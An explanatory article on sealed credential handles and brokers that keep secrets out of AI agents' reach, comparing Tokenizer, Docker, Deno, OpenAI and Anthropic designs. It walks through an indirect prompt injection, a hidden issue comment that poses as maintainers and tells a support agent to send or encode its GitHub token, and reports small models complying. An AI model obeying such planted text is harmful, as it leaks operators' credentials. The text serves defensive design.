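# Sealed credential handles for AI agents: letting an agent use a secret it cannot read

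## Agents, bearer credentials and prompt injection

A sealed credential handle is a reference that lets an AI agent use a password, key or token without being able to read it. When the agent needs access to an outside service, it gives the handle to a separate trusted program, the broker, which looks up the real secret and uses it on the agent's behalf. The agent never holds the secret, so it cannot give it away. Agents are unusually likely to give secrets away because they read text from strangers and sometimes follow instructions in it.

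### How an agent works

A large language model takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot open a file or send a message. An agent is a language model that a program, called the harness, runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's output causes actions. The harness sends the model a text containing the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model may reply with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness then carries out the call, appends the result to the text and sends all of it back. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call.

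All this text has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. The model keeps no record between calls, so the harness resends the earlier messages and tool results with each call. A string that enters the context on the third turn is still there on the thirtieth, unless the harness has trimmed it.

Some tools, such as a shell for running commands, are part of the harness. Others sit on a tool server, a program that lets an agent act on an outside service. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024 as a common format for listing and calling tools. The commands and code that the model writes usually run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a bad command from affecting the rest of the machine. The agent's code can still reach anything the operator puts inside the sandbox, including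 secrets.

### Bearer credentials

Most services that an agent calls require proof of the caller's identity, usually a bearer credential, which is a secret that gives access to whoever presents it. In *RFC 6750*, the internet standard for one common type, Jones and Hardt (2012) define a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in every way that any other possessor can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. In practice, the client puts the token in the Authorization header of a web request, and the server checks that the token is valid and serves the request. The server cannot tell from the token whether the sender is its owner or a thief. API keys and ordinary passwords work the same way.

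Some credentials can be used without being sent over the network. With SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, the holder of a private key signs a challenge instead of sending the key. This helps against an eavesdropper on the network, but much less against an agent that can read the key file, because anyone who receives a copy of the file can sign too.

The standard already calls for developers to protect tokens from disclosure in storage and in transport. Jones and Hardt also advise against putting a token in a web address, because some server will very likely log it. Expiry limits the damage from a leaked token, but the sample token in the standard lasts an hour, which is plenty of time for a script to copy a company's source code.

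These precautions suit a client that does only what its code specifies, but other people's text can steer an agent. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) observe in *CapSeal*, a broker design, that developers still mostly give secrets directly to the agent's process through environment variables, local files or forwarding sockets. The agent can then reveal the credential as well as use it.

### A support agent with a GitHub token

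Suppose a software company keeps its code on GitHub, a site where anyone with an account can open an issue (a public bug report or question). The company runs a support agent that reads each new issue, searches the code for a likely cause, adds labels and posts a reply. The agent needs a GitHub token to do this. The operator has put the token in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program and to any programs it starts. The token can write to the public repository and read a private one with unreleased code. The agent has a shell in a sandbox with internet access.

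The company is invented, but its set-up is common. Nakibly and Babo (2026) note in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that the agents sorting issues and reviewing code on GitHub often hold a GitHub token, and that many of them start on events any account can trigger, such as a new issue. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) found roughly 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that refer to Anthropic's ready-made agent for repositories, and several thousand more that refer to rival agents from OpenAI and Google.

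At the start of a session, the token is in the sandbox but not in the model's context. Then a request to GitHub fails. To find the cause, the agent runs a command that prints every environment variable, and the harness appends the output to the context. Ordinary operation then copies the token to other places. The harness sends it to the model's provider with each later call and writes it to the conversation log. If the agent saves notes on the session to a memory store, they may include the token, which could then reappear in a session next week. If somebody later asks for a script that closes stale issues, the model may paste the literal token into the code, which the agent then commits to the public repository. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists much the same places and adds error messages.

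An agent can leak credentials without an attacker. In *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, Udinmwen (2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file, read out the machine's environment variables instead and leaked live passwords. Deleting one copy of a leaked password leaves the others in place, so the operator's practical remedy is to revoke the credential and issue another.

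### One planted issue

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection* explains that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology distinguishes two types. In direct prompt injection, the user types the text. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants it in material that the model will process later, such as a web page, an email or an issue. The support agent is exposed to the indirect type every time a stranger files a bug. The attacker usually wants exfiltration, the transfer of a secret or private data to someone who is not entitled to it.

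An attacker opens a GitHub issue that describes a crash and adds an HTML comment below the description. GitHub does not display the comment on the page, but the agent receives it as part of the raw text. In the comment, the attacker poses as the maintainers, announces a diagnostic mode and asks the agent to send the value of the token variable to a web address.

The harness fetches the issue, including the comment, and appends it to the context. The model replies with a shell command that makes the request. The harness passes the command to the sandbox, where the shell replaces the variable's name with the token, and the request goes out. The attacker reads the token from a server log and presents it to GitHub from another machine. The token is valid, so GitHub serves the private repository. The agent may well continue its task as normal, labelling the issue and replying to its author.

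In this sequence, the token never entered the model's context, because the model wrote only the name of a variable and the sandbox supplied the value. Keeping a secret out of the context is therefore not enough if the code the agent runs can still read it.

Nakibly and Babo found real attempts much like this one. In July 2026, somebody filed what looked like a routine bug report for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. In a hidden comment, they addressed the project's duplicate-finding agent by its role, made up a maintenance mode, and told the agent to encode its GitHub token and copy it to a place where a later step might publish it. The encoding would have defeated the filter GitHub uses to mask secrets in logs.

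Such attacks are rare. Among 142.7 million issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments, Nakibly and Babo confirmed 43, or about one in 3.3 million. They counted only hidden text, so the true number is higher. But 24 of the 43 targeted a specific agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's actual tools or output fields, which means that the attacker had read the project's configuration first. The most common aim, in 19 cases, was to steal the agent's secrets. In November 2026, 34 of the 43 texts were still online and intact, some of them in issues that the maintainers had closed, because closing an issue does not remove its text.

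### Why telling the model to keep the secret enforces nothing

The simplest defence is to tell the model in the system prompt never to reveal the token. This may well make a leak less likely, but it cannot rule one out, because the instruction is only more text in the context, alongside the text of the issue. Models learn in training to give the operator's words more weight than a stranger's, but that is a tendency of the model, not a check carried out by another program. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that training a model to prioritise instructions, or marking which parts of a prompt are data, imposes a distinction on a technology that does not inherently have it. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", where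 "token" means a fragment of text, not a credential.

If a program lacks permission to open a file, the operating system refuses the request, regardless of what anyone has persuaded the program to attempt. The support agent has no equivalent check, so the shell will expand the variable for any command that names it.

Current models can resist many prompt injections on their own. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks offline against five current models, using mock tools that recorded requested actions without executing them. Four of the models never followed an injected instruction. The fifth, the smallest and fastest, complied with eight attacks, including four of the 19 that targeted secrets, though not with the Gemini CLI attack. This weakness matters because small, fast models are the natural choice for an agent that runs on every new issue. Resistance also interfered with legitimate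 work. One of the strongest models returned no answer in 22 of its 43 runs, which blocked the legitimate task along with the attack.

The replay is also a mild test. Each model responded only once to each text, and the people who wrote the texts had not tuned them against these five models. An attacker who can file issues for free can try more than once. If a model follows one planted instruction in a hundred and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one wording will probably resist a close variant, which lowers the chance, but an attacker also learns from failures, which raises it.

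Hostile text can also reach an agent with more authority than a GitHub issue has. Isbarov and colleagues ran eleven attack scenarios in live GitHub workflows with agents from four providers, and every provider was vulnerable to at least one severe attack in the configurations they tested. They acknowledge that the leading models increasingly resist instructions in the body of an issue or pull request. In their most damaging attacks, an outsider instead proposed a change that included a configuration file for the agent, and the agent's own software loaded the file as instructions from the operator. If those instructions conflict with a rule in the system prompt, the two have similar authority.

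The harness could instead search everything that leaves the sandbox for the token. This would catch accidental leaks, but it is weak against deliberate ones because, as Jin and colleagues point out, a model can transform a credential before passing it on. Even the simple encoding in the Gemini CLI attack is enough to get past a search for the exact string.

### Sealing and the confused deputy

If the agent cannot be relied on to guard the token, it can instead hold something useless to a thief. Morris (1973), in *Protection in Programming Languages*, describes a precise version of this idea from programming-language theory. A function called Createseal produces a new pair of operations, Sealᵢ and Unsealᵢ, each time a program calls it, where i is a serial number. Applying Sealᵢ to an object x gives a new object x′. Any program may store x′ or pass it along, but every operation on it fails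 except Unsealᵢ, which returns x. Morris also considers a variant in which everybody may seal and only one party can unseal. Programmers still use sealing, and the documentation of a current library, the Spritely Institute's *Sealers*, compares it to public-key cryptography without the cryptography. For the support agent, the sealed object would contain the GitHub token, and the unsealer would have to stay somewhere the agent's code cannot reach.

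An agent can do harm with a credential it cannot read. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system that had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user asked the compiler for debugging output and named the billing file as the place to put it. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the file, so the user never had to learn a password or copy a key. Hardy explains that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and had no way to state which one a given request relied on. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for someone who is not entitled to it. The NCSC recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", and the support agent fits that description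 because it has the company's token in its environment and a stranger's requests in its context.

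## What counts as a sealed handle

The operator of the support agent could replace the GitHub token in the sandbox with a dummy string, the name of a stored connection, an encrypted copy of the token, or a weaker token that expires in an hour. Some of these would still be worth stealing. A sealed handle is a reference to a secret or resource that its holder can present but cannot open, and that only a broker can redeem. Redeeming a handle means turning it into authenticated access without giving the secret to the agent.

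Three questions test whether something fits this definition.

- Theft: what does a stolen copy open on another machine? A copy of a sealed handle opens nothing unless the thief can also reach the broker and pass its checks.
- Disclosure: can the holder learn the secret by using the handle any number of times? With a sealed handle, the holder cannot. The number of uses matters because an agent runs in a loop, and a handle that gave away one character per request would give away a 40-character token in 40 requests.
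- Authority: does the broker already have the authority alone, or only when somebody presents the handle? Sealed handles exist in both kinds, but the answer affects what an attacker gains by guessing a handle or breaking into the broker.

### Fly.io's Tokenizer

The hosting company Fly.io built a broker, Tokenizer, whose handles are almost literally sealed. Toews (2023) explains in *Tokenized Tokens* that the company's main application, a Rails web application, was the part of its systems it trusted least, but it had to call other companies' services with bearer tokens. Fly.io wanted the application to use those tokens without handling them, and named the broker after the way payment processors replace card numbers with tokens. An agent has much in common with a web application that an attacker might take over, and in 2026 a Fly.io forum user proposed the same arrangement for sandboxed agents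 in *Sprites + Tokenizer*.

Tokenizer is a web proxy, a program that receives a client's requests and forwards them to their destination. It is stateless, so it keeps no database of secrets or clients, but it holds the private key of a Curve25519 key pair. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a message that only the holder of the private key can decrypt.

To make a handle, the operator encrypts the secret to Tokenizer's public key, together with rules about who may use it and where. For the support agent, the plaintext would contain roughly this:

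```
token:          the GitHub token
bearer_auth:    SHA-256 digest of a client password
allowed_hosts:  api.github.com
```

Encryption turns this into a sealed box, a block of ciphertext that the operator can leave in the sandbox. The digest lets Tokenizer check a password without the box having to contain it. The package documentation on pkg.go.dev (2023), the public index of code for the Go language, describes how a client uses a box. Applied to the support agent, the steps are these:

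1. The agent's code addresses a request to GitHub but sends it through Tokenizer. It puts the box in a header named Proxy-Tokenizer and the client password in a header named Proxy-Authorization.
2. Tokenizer decrypts the box with its private key. It checks the password against the digest and the destination against the allowed hosts.
3. If both checks pass, Tokenizer strips the two proxy headers and writes the real token into the Authorization header.
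4. Tokenizer sends the request to GitHub over an encrypted connection and returns the response to the agent's code.

The agent's code must send requests to Tokenizer over unencrypted HTTP, because a proxy cannot add a header to a request it cannot read. Fly.io therefore assumes a private network between the two, since an eavesdropper could capture both the sealed secret and the password for using it. For services that require signed requests instead of bearer tokens, Tokenizer can compute the signature with a sealed key without sending the key to the service.

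Without the allowed-host rule, this design would fail the disclosure test. An attacker who controls the client cannot decrypt the box, but can set up a server and send it a request through Tokenizer. Tokenizer would then decrypt the secret, write it into the header and deliver it to the attacker. A public service that echoes requests back to their sender would also expose the secret. Fly.io therefore lets the operator seal into the box a list of allowed hosts, or a pattern that the host name must match. The attacker cannot edit this rule, because any change to the ciphertext makes decryption fail, and making a new box would require the token they are trying to steal. But the rule is optional, and if the operator leaves it out, anyone with the box and the password can extract the secret this way.

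The theft test also depends on more than the encryption. GitHub would reject the box as a token, but the client password is likely to be in the same environment as the box, and a thief who takes both can use the token through Tokenizer from any machine that can reach it. For programs hosted on Fly.io, the project's current README, *Tokenizer*, describes a stronger rule that ties a box to one machine, so a copy is useless elsewhere.

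### Tokens that arrive in plaintext

Somebody has to handle a secret before sealing it. This hardly matters for a token that the operator pastes in once. It matters more with OAuth, the protocol behind "log in with Google" buttons, because new tokens arrive all the time. The user approves access at Google, Google sends the browser back with a one-time code, and the application exchanges the code for a bearer token, which it briefly holds in plaintext.

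Fly.io wrote a second program, SSOkenizer, to close this gap. It carries out the exchange in the application's place, seals the resulting token to Tokenizer's public key and passes on only the sealed token. SSOkenizer is part of the trusted system because it briefly holds each token unencrypted, but it cannot open tokens it sealed earlier because only Tokenizer has the private key.

Tokenizer has since added a similar exchange. A company can register a bot with GitHub as a GitHub App, which has a long-lived private key and uses it to obtain access tokens that last an hour. The operator seals the private key. When the client asks for access, Tokenizer signs the request to GitHub and receives the one-hour token. It then seals the token into a new box that works only for GitHub's API and returns the box to the client, which never sees the private key or the unsealed token.

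### Boxes and names

Tokenizer stores no GitHub token, so it cannot call GitHub on the company's behalf until somebody presents a box, and the box is useless without Tokenizer's private key. Together, the box and the key give access that neither gives alone, which capability researchers call rights amplification. A capability is an unforgeable reference that carries the right to use the thing it refers to. *"Rights Amplification" term alternate?*, a forum discussion among these researchers, gives the traditional example of a can and a can opener, and another of an encrypted file and the program that decrypts it. The participants complain that outsiders take the term to mean strengthening a single capability, when it means combining two.

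Docker's *Manage credentials* describes sandboxes for coding agents that contain a placeholder instead of the real API key. The key stays on the user's own machine, usually in the operating system's keychain, and the agent finds only the string `proxy-managed`. When the agent's code sends a request to GitHub, a proxy outside the sandbox recognises the domain, looks up the key and overwrites the authorization header. A placeholder for a secret already in a vault only names that secret, but `proxy-managed` does not identify any key. The proxy chooses the key by the request's destination, so it could make the same call without the string.

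Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, illustrate the same difference with two Unix commands that both copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two file names. Since it might receive any names, it has to run with the user's authority over every file. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes the open files to `cat`, which needs no other access. A broker with a vault is like `cp`, and Tokenizer is like `cat`.

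Unlike the compiler in Hardy's confused deputy example, Tokenizer has no credentials of its own to misapply, and each request relies on the box that came with it. The agent is still as easy to confuse as before, because a stranger can use an issue to trick it into presenting the box.

### Forgery, guessing, storage and revocation

Anyone can make a box, because the key for sealing is public. Morris noted that the holder of the unsealer therefore cannot depend on a sealed object having any particular properties. A forger cannot get access to the company's token this way, because people can seal only secrets they already know. But an attacker could seal a token for their own GitHub account and trick the agent into presenting that box, and the agent would then post the company's material to the attacker's account. A name such as `github` needs no forging because anybody can type it, so the broker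 has to decide whether to act based on the caller's identity.

Handles differ in how easily they can be guessed. Miller and Shapiro observe that only knowledge limits access to plain data, so anyone who can figure out a number, whether it is 3 or someone's private key, can have it. Nobody will guess a sealed box. The client password is easier to guess. The sample password in Fly.io's documentation has eight characters, so a thief with a stolen box and a route to the proxy could try likely passwords. Names are often public, and Docker's manual includes the name `proxy-managed`. A public name is harmless while the proxy serves only the sandboxes attached to it, but if a broker served anyone who knew the name, any reader of the manual could use the credential.

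The operator can keep boxes in an ordinary database or a backup. An attacker who copies Tokenizer's disk gets the private key but no tokens, while one who takes over a vault gets every secret in it. But the private key opens every box ever sealed to it, including forgotten copies in old logs, and an attacker who controls the running proxy can record each secret as it passes through. The authority test therefore separates the two designs most clearly on the day of a break-in, and less clearly a month later, when the attacker has had time to find boxes and record secrets.

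Names are easier to revoke than boxes. When the operator deletes a name's entry from the vault, every copy of the name stops working. Replacing a token is just as simple, because the name stays the same. Tokenizer has no list of the boxes in circulation, so it cannot cancel them individually. The operator has to either revoke the token at GitHub and seal a new one, or replace Tokenizer's key pair, which disables every box at once.

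### How a broker differs from an unsealer

Morris's Unsealᵢ returns the original object to its caller. If the agent could call such an operation, an attacker could plant instructions in an issue to make it do so, and the token would be in the model's context one step later. A broker unseals the credential and uses it without releasing it, and returns only the service's response to the agent.

Sealers and sealed handles also differ in purpose. In *On Ambient Authority and Sealers*, another discussion on the Spritely Institute's forum, a participant describes sealers as a way to pass a capability through someone who should not be able to use it. Alice issues a capability to Carol's public key and gives it to Bob, who can carry it but not use it. An agent's operator wants the agent to use the token repeatedly without being able to read it. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, permission covers what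 a program may do directly, and authority also covers the effects it can cause through other programs. An agent with a sealed handle has authority over the GitHub account without permission to use the token directly.

A closer ancestor is Hydra, an operating system from Carnegie Mellon University. *Protection in the Hydra Operating System*, by Cohen and Jefferson, describes how a user could hold a capability for an object, such as a file directory, without the rights to read or change its internal data. To use the directory, the user passed the capability to a procedure in the directory software. The operating system then gave the procedure a stronger version of the capability, using a template that only the directory software held, while the user's own capability stayed the same. Cohen and Jefferson call this unsealing, but the contents become accessible only inside the trusted procedure,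 as in a broker.

### Hard cases

Operators give agents several other things that look like sealed handles. The table shows how each does on the three tests, assuming the broker restricts destinations and the service does not return the secret in its response.

| What the agent holds | What a stolen copy opens elsewhere | Can the agent learn the secret through use? | What the broker can do alone |
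|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer box tied to one machine | Nothing | No | Nothing |
| Placeholder | Nothing | No | Everything |
| Connector name | Nothing | No | Everything |
| Session handle | Nothing, if the broker checks the session | No | Everything |
| Short-lived scoped token | The service, until expiry | It already has it | No broker |
| Macaroon | The service, within its restrictions | It already has it | No broker |
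| Secret fetched from a vault at run time | The service | Yes, at the first fetch | Everything |
| "op://" reference that the agent can resolve | Nothing without a login to the vault | Yes, at the first use | Everything |

Placeholders qualify, although they serve different purposes. Docker also has an experimental kind for programs that check a key's format or send it in the body of a request. The sandbox contains a random string beginning `sbx-cs-`, and the proxy replaces it with the real value wherever it appears in a request to the configured hosts. This string selects a secret, whereas `proxy-managed` is mainly for software that requires a key to be present. In both cases, access depends on running behind the right proxy, so a thief can't gain access by copying the string alone.

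A connector name, such as "github" or "work calendar", is the label an agent uses to choose among accounts a user has already connected. It counts as a sealed handle as long as the broker learns the user's identity from the connection itself. If the model could write a different user's name into a tool call and get that person's account, the label would work as a password for anyone who could guess it.

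A session handle, as used in CapSeal, is a random string that a broker issues for one run of an agent and matches to a secret in its own table. It resembles the cookie that keeps a person logged in to a website. Many websites accept a stolen cookie from any machine, and a poorly designed broker could accept a stolen handle in the same way. The handle would then be a bearer credential for the broker, so anyone who had it could use the secret without being able to read it.

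Short-lived scoped tokens fail the theft test. A scoped token permits only certain actions, and a GitHub App's access token expires after an hour, but until then GitHub will accept it from anyone. In the planted-issue attack, the attacker's server receives the token seconds after the agent reads the comment. The operator loses less than with a permanent, unrestricted token, so scoping is worth adding to sealing. Tokenizer's boxes for one-hour tokens combine the two.

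Macaroons are a more flexible form of scoped token. Fly.io's *Operationalizing Macaroons* describes them as bearer tokens that the holder can narrow without asking the issuer. The issuer starts with a secret key K and computes a signature σ₀ = HMAC(K, identifier), where HMAC is a function that mixes a key and a message into a short code. To add a restriction c₁, such as "read only", the holder computes σ₁ = HMAC(σ₀, c₁), attaches c₁ and discards σ₀. The service knows K, so it can check the result by recomputing the chain. A later holder can add restrictions but cannot remove them, because σ₀ cannot be recovered from σ₁. An operator could limit a macaroon to one repository for ten minutes before giving it to an agent. Anyone who stole it could still use it on that repository until it expired, so a macaroon is a narrowly scoped bearer credential, not a sealed handle.

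Fetching a secret from a vault at run time keeps it out of configuration files but does not seal it if the application can still read it. Toews praises vaults for recording who read which secret and for making secrets easier to replace, but notes that most secrets are bearer tokens, which an application can use only by reading them into its own memory. An attacker who exploits a bug in the application can then read them too. An agent with a vault login has the same weakness even without a bug, because a persuasive comment on an issue may be enough to make it leak a secret. Vaults can protect secrets better by acting as brokers. HashiCorp Vault, which Fly.io was using, can sign a time-limited web address for Amazon's cloud or call certain services directly, without releasing the underlying secret. Fly.io also gave its application a vault login that could write customers' secrets but not read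 them.

The last case shows that the same string can be a sealed handle in one setup but not in another. The password manager 1Password lets users refer to a stored secret by a path such as `op://Work/Anthropic/credential`. Docker users can register such a path with the proxy. 1Password's command-line tool then resolves it on the host, outside the sandbox, and the proxy caches the result for 55 minutes by default. The agent sees only a placeholder. But if the operator installs the tool inside the sandbox and logs it in, the agent can resolve the path with one command and print the secret. Anyone checking a product that advertises secret references has to find out which process can resolve them.

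A single setting can make the same difference. Docker normally keeps OAuth tokens on the host, but a configuration package can turn on the `passthrough` option, which sends the real token into the sandbox. Docker also warns that if a user logs in through OAuth from inside a third-party agent's sandbox, the real token is stored there.

### ssh-agent and factotum

Programs that use keys on behalf of other programs are much older than AI agents. The best known is ssh-agent, which holds a user's private SSH keys. Despite its name, it contains no language model and acts as the broker. *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol* (D. Miller, 2026) defines its messages, and became an internet standard only in May 2026. A client can ask for a list of the available keys, and receives each public key with a comment. To log in somewhere, it sends one of those public keys with the data to sign, and gets either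 a signature or a refusal. The standard defines messages for adding and removing keys, but none for reading a private key.

The handle in this case is the public key, which the user may have published and which gives no access by itself. A sound signature scheme guarantees that nobody can work out the private key from signatures, even on messages they choose, so the disclosure test holds for any number of uses. The broker alone holds the authority, and it relies on controlling who can connect to it. A user can forward that connection to another machine. Docker forwards it to its sandboxes, so the agent's code can request signatures for Git but cannot copy the key. Whoever loads a key can also give it a lifetime in seconds or require the user to confirm each signature.

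The research operating system Plan 9 extended the idea to many kinds of login. *Security in Plan 9* (Cox, Grosse and colleagues, 2002) describes a program called factotum that holds all of a user's keys and implements the authentication protocols. To log in, a mail client describes the key it needs, for instance `server=x.y.com proto=apop`, and factotum finds a match. The client then relays messages between factotum and the mail server until the login succeeds. It does not interpret the messages and cannot extract a secret from them. Cox and colleagues also changed the operating system so that it never wrote factotum's memory to disk and other programs, even those belonging to the same user, could not read that memory.

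An attacker who got into the machine could not read the keys, but could still have factotum log in for them. The user could therefore add a `confirm` attribute to sensitive keys, such as those to a bank account, which made factotum ask the user for approval before each use.

Factotum also issued a handle whose design came close to passing the theft test. When a process needed to continue as a different user, factotum made a string from the two user names and a random value, and gave the operating system only a hash of it. When the process presented the string, the operating system checked its hash against the stored one, changed the process's user, and discarded the stored hash. The string worked only once, on one machine, and expired after a timeout.

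Factotum did disclose passwords for services that expected them in plaintext. If a key was marked as belonging to such a service, factotum gave the password to the program that asked, because that program relayed the messages and one of them had to contain the password. SSH avoids this problem because a signature made for one login can't be used for another. A bearer token, like a plaintext password, has to be in the request that reaches the service. To keep it from the agent, the broker must either add it after the request has left the sandbox or make the request itself.

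## Where and how a broker redeems a handle

Many brokers for agents add the secret to a request after it has left the sandbox, so ordinary programs can keep working with a dummy value. Others make the whole request themselves, compute a signature, or type a password into a web page while the agent is not reading it. Where a broker redeems a handle affects which programs and protocols the agent can use and how much of each request it controls.

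### Substitution at the network edge

Deno, a company best known for its JavaScript runtime, runs a hosted sandbox for code that language models write and nobody reviews. The operator gives each secret a name, a value and a list of approved hosts. Adapted to the support agent, the setting looks like this:

```
secrets: {
  GITHUB_TOKEN: {
    hosts: ["api.github.com"],
    value: process.env.GITHUB_TOKEN,
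  },
}
```

This code runs outside the sandbox, so `process.env` refers to the operator's own environment. Inside the sandbox, the variable holds a placeholder, a long random-looking string that begins with `DENO_SECRET_PLACEHOLDER_`. If the agent prints every environment variable to debug a failed request, it sees the placeholder instead of the secret.

Suppose the agent wants to reply to issue 412. As Willison (2026) explains, calls to the approved host pass through a proxy that recognises the placeholders. The steps are much the same in other products:

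1. The agent's code reads the variable and builds an ordinary request to GitHub, with the placeholder in the Authorization header.
2. The sandbox's network routes the request through the proxy.
3. The proxy decrypts the request and checks its destination against the approved hosts.
4. If the host matches, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token.
5. The proxy encrypts the request again, sends it to GitHub and returns the response.

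The agent's code sends this:

```
POST /repos/acme/app/issues/412/comments HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer DENO_SECRET_PLACEHOLDER_b14043a2...
Content-Type: application/json

{"body": "This looks like a duplicate of #388."}
```

GitHub receives this:

```
POST /repos/acme/app/issues/412/comments HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer [the real GitHub token]
Content-Type: application/json

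{"body": "This looks like a duplicate of #388."}
```

The third step takes preparation because HTTPS is designed to stop anyone between the client and GitHub from reading the request. The client expects a certificate for `api.github.com` from a certificate authority, an organisation whose signature it trusts. The sandbox's provider creates its own authority and adds it to the trusted list inside the sandbox. The client then accepts the certificate that the proxy presents in GitHub's name. Docker describes its proxy as a man in the middle by design.

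Cloudflare (2026) creates a new, short-lived certificate authority for each sandbox, so someone who stole one authority's key could not use it to impersonate websites to other sandboxes. Vercel's firewall (*Sandbox firewall*) also has one authority per sandbox, and decrypts only connections to domains the operator has set a rule for. Tokenizer needs no certificate authority because its clients send their requests unencrypted.

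According to Docker's *Architecture*, a sandbox's network policy checks a request's destination before the proxy looks up the key and rewrites the header, so a request to a forbidden domain fails without the proxy touching any secret. The built-in `github` setting covers six domains, including those for raw files, gists and the Copilot assistant. Cloudflare and Vercel need no placeholder because their proxies add the header to requests for a given domain. On Cloudflare, the operator writes the code that does this, and the code can choose a different key for each sandbox.

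OpenAI has a similar arrangement for the containers in which its models run shell commands. In OpenAI's *Shell*, each entry in the `domain_secrets` setting has a domain, a name and a value. The model and the container receive only a placeholder name, such as `$API_KEY`, and a helper program applies the value to requests for the approved domain. Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026), in *From model to agent*, describe this helper as a proxy that carries all the container's outbound traffic. OpenAI's sample request goes to httpbin.org, a test service that returns the headers it receives.

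OpenAI's containers have no network access until an administrator approves specific domains and the developer enables them in the request. Deno lets its sandboxes reach any host by default, so a hijacked agent can send the placeholder to an attacker, but the attacker can't use it. For sandboxes that developers run themselves, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends an external proxy, which the developer has to set up. One OpenAI key remains readable inside such a sandbox, but it can only connect the sandbox to OpenAI's service.

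In all these products the agent still writes nearly the whole request. It chooses the method, the path and the body, so it can close an issue as easily as label one. In some products it also chooses where in the request the secret goes. *Providers*, part of NVIDIA's documentation for its OpenShell sandboxes, lists header values, query parameters and parts of the URL path as places where the proxy will resolve a placeholder. The operator can also allow placeholders in request bodies.

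The broker in Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* replaces placeholders with real secrets in both request headers and bodies unless the operator turns one off. Anthropic notes that headers alone are enough for most services, and that agents often assemble request bodies from the content they are working on. If the support agent copied its placeholder into a public comment, a broker that substitutes in bodies would post the real token.

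Brokers also differ in how they handle a placeholder sent to the wrong host. Anthropic's broker forwards the placeholder unchanged if the network allows the request. OpenShell's proxy rejects the request with a 403 error and records a security finding. This is more useful to an operator because the finding may be the first sign of an attempted theft.

Substitution fails when a program must process the secret before sending it. A client that checks the format of its key at startup may reject the placeholder. For such cases, Docker lets the operator choose a placeholder with the right prefix and length. Other clients join a username and password and encode the result in base64 for a header, which hides the placeholder from a simple text search. OpenShell's proxy decodes the header, substitutes the secret and encodes the result again.

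A client may also exchange the stored secret for a session token. Anthropic's broker edits only outbound requests, so the new token arrives in the sandbox in plaintext. Anthropic advises operators to make the exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault. Fly.io's SSOkenizer does much the same for OAuth.

### A tool server with a vault

Managed Agents, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, is a hosted service for long-running agents. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an earlier design in which the session log, the harness and the sandbox shared one container. The container also held credentials, and code written by Claude could read them. An attacker could steal these credentials with one successful prompt injection, then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions and give those sessions work.

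Anthropic's engineers considered narrower tokens but rejected them because that approach relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable. Instead, they moved the harness out of the container and made the sandbox a tool that the harness calls. They then kept credentials out of the sandbox's reach, using different methods for tool servers and Git repositories.

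With a tool server, the support agent would reply to issue 412 like this:

1. Before the session, the operator stores GitHub's OAuth token in a vault under the tool server's address, and names that vault when starting the session.
2. The model writes a tool call with the issue number and the text of the comment.
3. The call goes to a dedicated MCP proxy, together with a token associated with the session.
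4. The proxy uses the session token to find the matching credential in the vault, and calls the outside service with it.
5. The result goes back to the model.

The agent sees the tool's description and its result. It can vary only the arguments, so it cannot use the server to delete a repository unless the server has a tool for that. Neither the model nor the harness handles the credential. Each vault holds one end user's credentials and the operator selects the vault, so a company can serve many customers with the same agent without relying on the model to pick the right account. Anthropic also renews OAuth tokens as they expire if the operator has supplied the means to do so.

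The disadvantage is that somebody has to write a tool for every action. Existing command-line programs can't use a credential that only the MCP proxy can fetch. Anthropic later added placeholders to the same vaults, and its *New in Claude Managed Agents* illustrates the need for both methods with Notion, a workspace application company that already offered MCP tools but used its command-line program to add file uploads. Docker's sandboxes also combine the two methods, with a credential proxy for web requests and a separate gateway for tool servers, which may run on the user's machine outside the sandbox.

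For Git repositories, Anthropic attaches access to the resource in advance. While setting up the sandbox, the service uses the repository's token to clone the code, then adds the token to the local Git remote, the setting for where Git sends changes. The agent can then run `git push` and `git pull`, choosing which commits and branches to push within the token's permissions. It can't post a comment this way, because comments are not part of Git.

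Anthropic does not explain where the repository token is kept. A common way to give Git a token is to include it in the remote repository's URL. Git then saves the URL as plain text in `.git/config`, and the agent could print the token with one command. A credential helper outside the sandbox would prevent this, as would a proxy that adds the token to Git's requests. Anthropic says the sandbox can never reach the tokens, which implies a setup of this kind, but operators who want to copy the design have to work out the mechanism themselves.

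Anthropic does not state when the session token expires, whether code in the sandbox can read it, or whether the proxy would accept it from another machine. If the proxy accepted it from any machine, someone who stole the token could use every tool connected to the session.

### Brokers that sign requests

Some services never receive the secret at all. Amazon's cloud, AWS, gives each customer an access key ID, which is not confidential, and a secret key. The client uses the secret key to sign each request, and AWS computes the same signature to check it. The scheme, Signature Version 4, derives a signing key in four steps:

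```
k1 = HMAC("AWS4" + secret key, date)
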